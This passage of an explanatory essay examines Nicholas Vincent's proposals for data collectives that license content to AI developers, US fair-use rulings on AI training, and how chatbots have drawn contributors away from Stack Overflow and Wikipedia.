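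The collective would then need to know what its data is worth. Researchers could estimate this from the leave-one-out influence of the whole pool. In Vincent's example, a valuation service finds that news data improves a model's performance on questions about current events by 15%, and a collective of journalists uses the figure in its negotiations. He suggests governments or universities could publish such estimates, much as the US Department of Agriculture publishes crop prices for farmers.

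A 15% improvement is not enough to set a price, because its size depends on which questions the researchers ask, and the developer may be able to get the same improvement from another collective. Prices from earlier deals would help, and Vincent's journalists look at what similar collectives received, but 57 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues studied had no public price.

Standard templates would spare each collective from drafting a contract from scratch. They would set separate terms for training and retrieval, and perhaps for evaluation. Under a template Vincent calls "Retrieval-Attribution", a chatbot could look up an article and display it for a fixed fee, as long as it cited the source. "Research-Open" would allow free academic use with attribution. Contracts would also specify whether a developer may train further models on the outputs, and how either side can end the agreement.

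Ending an agreement is hard if the developer has already trained on the data. Vincent therefore advises collectives to sell a recurring supply that they can stop. A news collective could deliver each day's articles for a monthly fee and cut off delivery if the developer broke the contract. The developer would keep its trained model, but its chatbot would soon lack recent news. This threat is much weaker for novelists and photographers, because a developer may be content with the work it already has.

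Crawlers also need to read the licensing terms. Vincent mentions Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of web companies including Reddit and Yahoo launched in September 2025. A website owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file. The file can allow search engines to index a page but require payment for AI training, which robots.txt alone cannot do. A related non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate on behalf of websites, much like the data collectives Vincent has in mind.

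A crawler can ignore an RSL file as easily as robots.txt, so Vincent would add other means of enforcement. Auditors could trace where training data came from, and developers could be required to save copies of a model at intervals during training. A "Data Relations Board" could settle disputes faster than the courts.

Vincent imagines a journalist in 2030 whose collective licenses her articles along with those of 50,000 other writers. Her share is "not life-changing money", he writes, but she knows which companies trained on her work. For comparison, News Corp's deal is reportedly worth about $50 million a year, which would give 50,000 writers $1,000 each before the collective's costs.

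### Why AI companies might agree to pay

Vincent's appeal to AI companies rests on their fear of distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. He invents a large American company that is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to such a rival. New Data Rules would stop the rival, but the company would have to make $2 billion in back payments to people whose data it had scraped, and pay $1 billion more for data over the next year:

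$5 billion − $2 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion

The company gains $2 billion, but only if the rules save every contract. If they saved 60% of them, the company would keep $3 billion and pay $3 billion, gaining nothing. The example also treats revenue as profit. If serving those customers cost half of what they paid, saving all the contracts would be worth $2.5 billion, and the company would be $0.5 billion worse off. But it would make the back payments only once, so the result could be better in later years.

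An AI company would gain more from rules that stopped distillation but did not require the company to pay creators. Vincent admits that any developer would like an exemption from paying, but thinks such exemptions could eventually make it harder for AI companies to sell their own outputs. His argument is more direct for companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, which also sell tools to writers and artists and need those customers to have an income.

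Large companies may also welcome licensing as a way to raise their rivals' costs. In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) argue that this motive may lead companies such as OpenAI and Amazon to pay for content they could lawfully use for free. If licensing becomes a normal expense, start-ups may be unable to afford it, and collective bargaining would then strengthen the companies Vincent wants it to restrain. Vincent and colleagues suggest that collectives could help by sharing some data under open licences that exclude only the market leaders.

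Vincent discloses conflicting interests. As an author of papers and code, he wants credit for his work. But computer science researchers also benefit when technology companies make money, because those companies fund grants and student internships. He also supports open knowledge, which stricter Data Rules could restrict.

### Whether licensing can cover enough data

In *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag writes that existing licensing deals cover "a tiny fraction" of the data that leading language models need. In a longer essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, he reports a calculation he made with Peter Yu. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), and the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to publish that much, which implies that it publishes about 47 million tokens a year.

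Sag sees no way to license the rest. Nobody manages the rights to most of the web, and finding each of the millions of owners would cost more than their work is worth. ASCAP, an American society, partly solves this problem for music by collecting fees for songwriters and paying them according to how often people play their songs. Developers have no reliable way to count how often a model uses a particular blog post, so a similar society for AI would have to divide its money more or less equally. $1 billion split among 100 million people is $10 each, before the cost of finding them.

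This objection is strong against a rule requiring a licence for everything on the web, but weaker against Vincent's proposal, which could succeed with a limited number of collectives that hold scarce data. Sag himself thinks there is a case for licences when a chatbot retrieves current articles and quotes or closely paraphrases them. He also points out that many deals are mainly about access. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, for example, so Google and OpenAI pay it partly for reliable access to those posts. A collective could also sell access, but only if its members' work were not already free to copy elsewhere.

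### What US courts have decided

How much a collective can charge also depends on what a developer may do without the collective's permission. If training is fair use, a developer can refuse to pay and still train on any copy it obtains lawfully. Otherwise, copyright owners can demand payment or sue.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He suggested that others might succeed with better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts of each case.

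According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, and the settlement received approval in July 2026. That is more than twice the total of the public prices Jia and colleagues found. But the authors' strongest claim concerned piracy, so the sum is a poor guide to what a developer would pay to use books it had bought.

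On 29 September 2026, Thomson Reuters won the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Its contractors wrote training questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion.

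Brinsa (2026) describes the court's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, but the court found that it had used them for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. Ross could have based its questions on free court opinions but chose the headnotes because they were easier. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

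Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If Mills is right, each new licensing deal would help the next creator who sues. Brinsa's more detailed account supports a narrower reading, in which the harm came from Ross trying to replace Westlaw in its own market. The court emphasised that Ross's system was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

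According to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, US courts had not settled by 5 November 2026 whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. The Ross decision most helps creators whose work a developer uses to build a direct competitor, such as a legal publisher facing a rival search tool. A collective of forum users would find it harder to show harm from a competing product, and would have to bargain mainly over access to new posts.

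## Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the open web

Access to new posts is only worth paying for if people keep writing them. Vincent has long worried that AI products could discourage people from contributing by answering questions so well that few visit the sites the answers came from. This problem is called the paradox of reuse, because a product built on a community's content can draw away the people who maintain it. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, introduced the idea in a 2015 talk, and it shaped Vincent's doctoral work.

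### How the paradox of reuse works

The early worry was about Google, which had begun to show facts from Wikipedia in boxes on its results page. Someone who finds the answer in a box doesn't need to open the article. But people have to visit Wikipedia to edit it, and almost 60% of its revenue came from donation banners on its pages, so fewer visits could mean fewer editors and less money. The articles would then get worse, and eventually Google's answers would too.

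McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested the first part of this chain. For two to three weeks, 22 people used a browser extension that secretly removed Wikipedia content from some of their Google results. Participants clicked on something in 26.1% of searches when links to Wikipedia were visible, but in only 14.0% when the extension hid those links. Wikipedia also depended on Google, which accounted for 84.5% of the participants' visits to it.

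In a second experiment, with 224 online workers, the extension hid the boxes but left the links. The share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. Hiding the boxes also reduced the share of answers that named Google as the source of the information, from 52% to 9%.

This is good evidence that the boxes diverted readers. Neither experiment measured editing, so the claim that fewer visits would lead to worse articles remained a prediction.

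Search engines eased the problem by linking to Wikipedia more often. Two days after ChatGPT appeared, Vincent published *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, in which he described language models as "machines drilling away at their own foundations". ChatGPT's answers had no links, and they drew on many communities besides Wikipedia, including Reddit and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Very few visitors contribute to such sites. Vincent cited a rough estimate from 2011 that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit. If one in every 100 people who search for a programming answer becomes a contributor, a site loses that contributor when a chatbot keeps all 100 away.

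Vincent suggested that chatbots cite their sources and encourage frequent users to visit the communities behind the answers. AI companies could also share some of their profits with those communities, for example to build better tools for Reddit's users. He preferred this to paying individuals, since payment for edits clashes with the volunteer spirit of Wikipedia.

### The tipping-point argument

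By February 2025, Vincent was making a stronger claim. Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez, in *Tipping Points for Content Ecosystems*, argue that AI products could push online communities past a point from which they cannot recover, and that AI in 2030 might be weaker than in 2024 as a result. They imagine a site where one visitor in 100 contributes something, and one contribution in 100 is good enough for a carefully chosen training set:

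100 visits per contribution × 100 contributions per good document = 10,000 visits per good document

If each good document contains 600 tokens, the 10,000 documents from 100 million visits contain 6 million tokens. At that rate, it would take 100 billion visits to produce 6 billion tokens, close to what Microsoft used for its small Phi-1 model. Halving the traffic halves the number of good documents. If the remaining visitors are also half as likely to contribute, the number falls to a quarter of the original.

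These numbers show a decline but no tipping point, because the calculation assumes that every lost visit does the same harm. For a tipping point, losses have to cause further losses, as they might if unanswered questions drove away the people who still asked them. That could well happen, but the calculation doesn't include it. AI developers keep their copies of old posts, so a community's collapse would not make new models worse at old subjects, but they might fall behind on new ones. Vincent and colleagues call the argument partly speculative and accept that companies might pay people for equivalent data or find training methods that need less of it.

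### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow provides the clearest test. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT still did poorly. If all five sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT probably caused any extra fall in activity on Stack Overflow afterwards.

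The researchers used data from January 2022 to May 2023. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites, and the drop had reached about 25% by the end. They consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that Stack Overflow was losing good questions and answers as well as bad ones.

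That was only the beginning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain the whole decline. It has fallen by another 99% since. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real drop is probably steeper.

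Researchers disagree about who left. Studies cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that newer users accounted for most of the early decline and that the remaining questions were harder, which would mean chatbots had mainly taken over routine problems. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell less than posts by established users. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors also found that high-reputation users were leaving at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Losing experts would do more lasting damage than losing newcomers, because experts write the answers.

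Stack Overflow's head of community replied in October 2026 that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The old answers are still there, and the company sells AI developers access to them. But the site gains fewer than 1,000 questions a month, so it will contain little about software released next year.

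Wikipedia has lost far less. According to Vincent and Pham (2026) in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, the Wikimedia Foundation reported an 8% decline in human page views after it improved its bot detection. Crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers can otherwise hide a fall in human visits. The figure covers only reading, so it doesn't show whether Wikipedia is losing editors.

### Quasi-enclosure

Vincent and Pham accept that AI products are getting better, although they should be getting worse if they are destroying the communities they learned from. They don't think this improvement shows that communities never mattered. In their account, people still produce useful knowledge, but it now goes elsewhere. A programmer who fixed a bug in 2015 might have posted the solution on Stack Overflow for anyone to read. In 2026 the same programmer works through the problem with a coding agent, and the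 AI company gets the record and may use it to train its next model unless the user has opted out. Other programmers then benefit from the solution through that model.

The next model is a club good, like a streaming service. Many people can use it at once, but its owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. Stack Overflow's public archive was closer to a public good, which anyone can use without paying or leaving less for others.

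Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land for private use. Vincent and Pham use the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's term "quasi-enclosure" to describe a situation where companies have fenced off the new data, but the public still gets much of the benefit through free or cheap AI products. They consider this precarious because companies are selling some of these products at a loss and could stop at any time. In their example, a company ends its $200-a-month subscription and offers only a $100,000-a-month package for managers who want to replace their staff.

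*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) offers some support for the claim that work is moving out of public view. It followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Developers used to take part in more public discussion during periods when they produced more code, but after mid-2022 that link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, the change came when each person said they had started using AI. The link weakened most for exchanges that a chatbot can easily replace, such as asking for help with an error. However, the study had no data on what developers told their AI tools, so it cannot show that the missing discussions ended up in company databases.

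Quasi-enclosure answers the objection that the paradox of reuse predicted a decline in AI that never came, but it also makes the paradox less useful as a threat. A company that learns from millions of conversations with its own customers can do without Stack Overflow, and those customers are now the ones with data to withhold. Vincent and Pham allow that the harm may take longer to appear. They would like regulators or the companies themselves to make these conversations easier to export, so that users could share them publicly.

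### What leverage Wikipedia's editors have

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and reuse its text, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Editors can't take back what they have already written, so they can only affect what happens in the future.

One option is for Wikipedia's editors to stop work. A small number of people write most of Wikipedia, so a strike would not need millions of participants. Without them, articles would go out of date and vandalism would stay up longer. AI companies would notice when their chatbots looked up recent events, but readers would suffer sooner and more, because a company can turn to news sites for fresh facts. The damage would also reach other volunteer communities. *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens*, an earlier paper by Vincent and colleagues, found that Wikipedia provides substantial value to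 Reddit and Stack Overflow and gets little in return.

The Wikimedia Foundation could instead limit crawlers, as the WIRED op-ed urged large sites to do. This would relieve its servers, but the licence allows others to host copies, so a determined developer could get the text elsewhere. Strict limits could also inconvenience readers mistaken for bots, and researchers and hobbyists who download articles in bulk. If chatbots then cited Wikipedia less, it would lose still more visitors.

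Charging companies for convenience does readers the least harm. Wikimedia Enterprise sells companies reliable, high-volume access while the articles stay free for everyone. Vincent called the program's impact "mostly speculative" in 2022, but by 2025 he was recommending that such programs expand. If a developer can collect and process the free copies for $1 million a year, however, it has little commercial reason to pay much more than that for a better service. The money also goes to the foundation, which can spend it on servers and software but can't use it to replace the readers who might have become editors.

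Editors might do better to ask for visitors than for money. McMahon and colleagues suggested that Google put edit and donation buttons inside its boxes, and a chatbot could do the same next to an answer based on Wikipedia. Readers would lose nothing, and the buttons would address the paradox directly. Editors could also cite the 2017 experiments in such negotiations, since they showed how much worse Google's results were without Wikipedia.

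On Reddit and Stack Overflow, by contrast, a company controls access to users' posts and signs the licensing deals. That company has more to sell than the Wikimedia Foundation does, but its interests differ from its users'. Users who stop posting reduce the value of future deals, though the company can keep selling the archive. Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions, a far bigger withdrawal than any organised data strike has achieved, but its contributors gained no concessions from it. They had made no demands, and many had left to use the AI products a strike would have targeted.

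### Paid data and free knowledge

Wikipedia also poses a problem for Vincent's proposals. Data collectives can charge for information only if developers can't get it for free, and Wikipedia exists to give information away. Vincent calls this tension "a really big deal" in *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*. In his example, a group of writers forms a collective, works out what its data is worth and starts negotiating with an AI company. If researchers meanwhile publish a huge set of textbooks on the same subjects under an open licence, the price of the writers' work could fall to zero.

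Leave-one-out influence shows why. Suppose the writers' data raises a model's score on chemistry questions from 70% to 80%, so the collective can offer the company a 10-point improvement. If a model trained on the free textbooks scores 80% without the writers' data, they can offer no improvement. The researchers have unintentionally broken the writers' strike, and students everywhere have better textbooks. This hardly seems like a harm that policy should prevent, and Vincent doesn't propose to prevent it. He describes the conflict as a "bitter pill" for both sides, because stricter Data Rules would also restrict the flow of some knowledge.

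His first safeguard is to treat a new rule as probably bad if Wikipedia or an open-source software project would violate it. A rule requiring every exchange of data to go through a collective and a standard contract would fail this test, since it could shut down volunteer projects overnight. The test is useful for rejecting bad rules, but a rule could pass it and still harm Wikipedia by making contribution a little more tedious.

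He also supports preference signals, such as those proposed by Creative Commons, the organisation behind many open licences. These would let people publish work openly while stating which AI uses they accept. Like robots.txt, they depend on developers choosing to respect them, unless a law or contract requires it.

Publicly funded AI would tackle quasi-enclosure more directly. Governments could pay for computing power and run AI services themselves, and people could donate data for use only by certain kinds of organisation. A public body would have less reason to withdraw a useful model that was losing money, though it would still depend on politicians to renew its budget.

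Vincent's most ambitious idea is a public list of everything that is free for AI training. He imagines a researcher in 2030 downloading government records, works whose copyright has expired and Wikipedia articles without worrying about anyone's rights. A democratic process would update the list regularly. Writers could check it before spending money on material that developers already have. The collective in his example might have learned this from the list if the textbooks had come out first. He also suggests that some organisations, perhaps universities or non-profits, should get clear permission to train on Common Crawl.

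Deciding what goes on the list is hard. Vincent would leave disputed cases such as scholarly papers to the communities concerned, but their members may disagree. Most chemists might vote to make their papers free for training, while those who earn money from textbooks vote against it. If the majority's decision binds them, they lose the bargaining power that collectives were supposed to provide.

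A simpler alternative is to let everyone scrape everything, including the outputs of rival models. No company could then keep a lead for long, because competitors would copy its best model cheaply. Small laboratories could afford to compete, and volunteers would have no new rules to follow. This argument is attractive to anyone who fears concentrated power as much as Vincent does.

Vincent thinks a right to scrape deserves discussion but expects the loss of "bargaining, leverage, and friction" to outweigh the benefits. His fuller reason comes from his 2025 paper on collective bargaining, which predicts, with little support, that the richest companies gain most from information everyone shares. Quasi-enclosure is a better argument against the proposal. A right to scrape would cover public web pages and whatever a model produces for its users, but not the private conversations on a company's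 servers, where much of the new knowledge is going.
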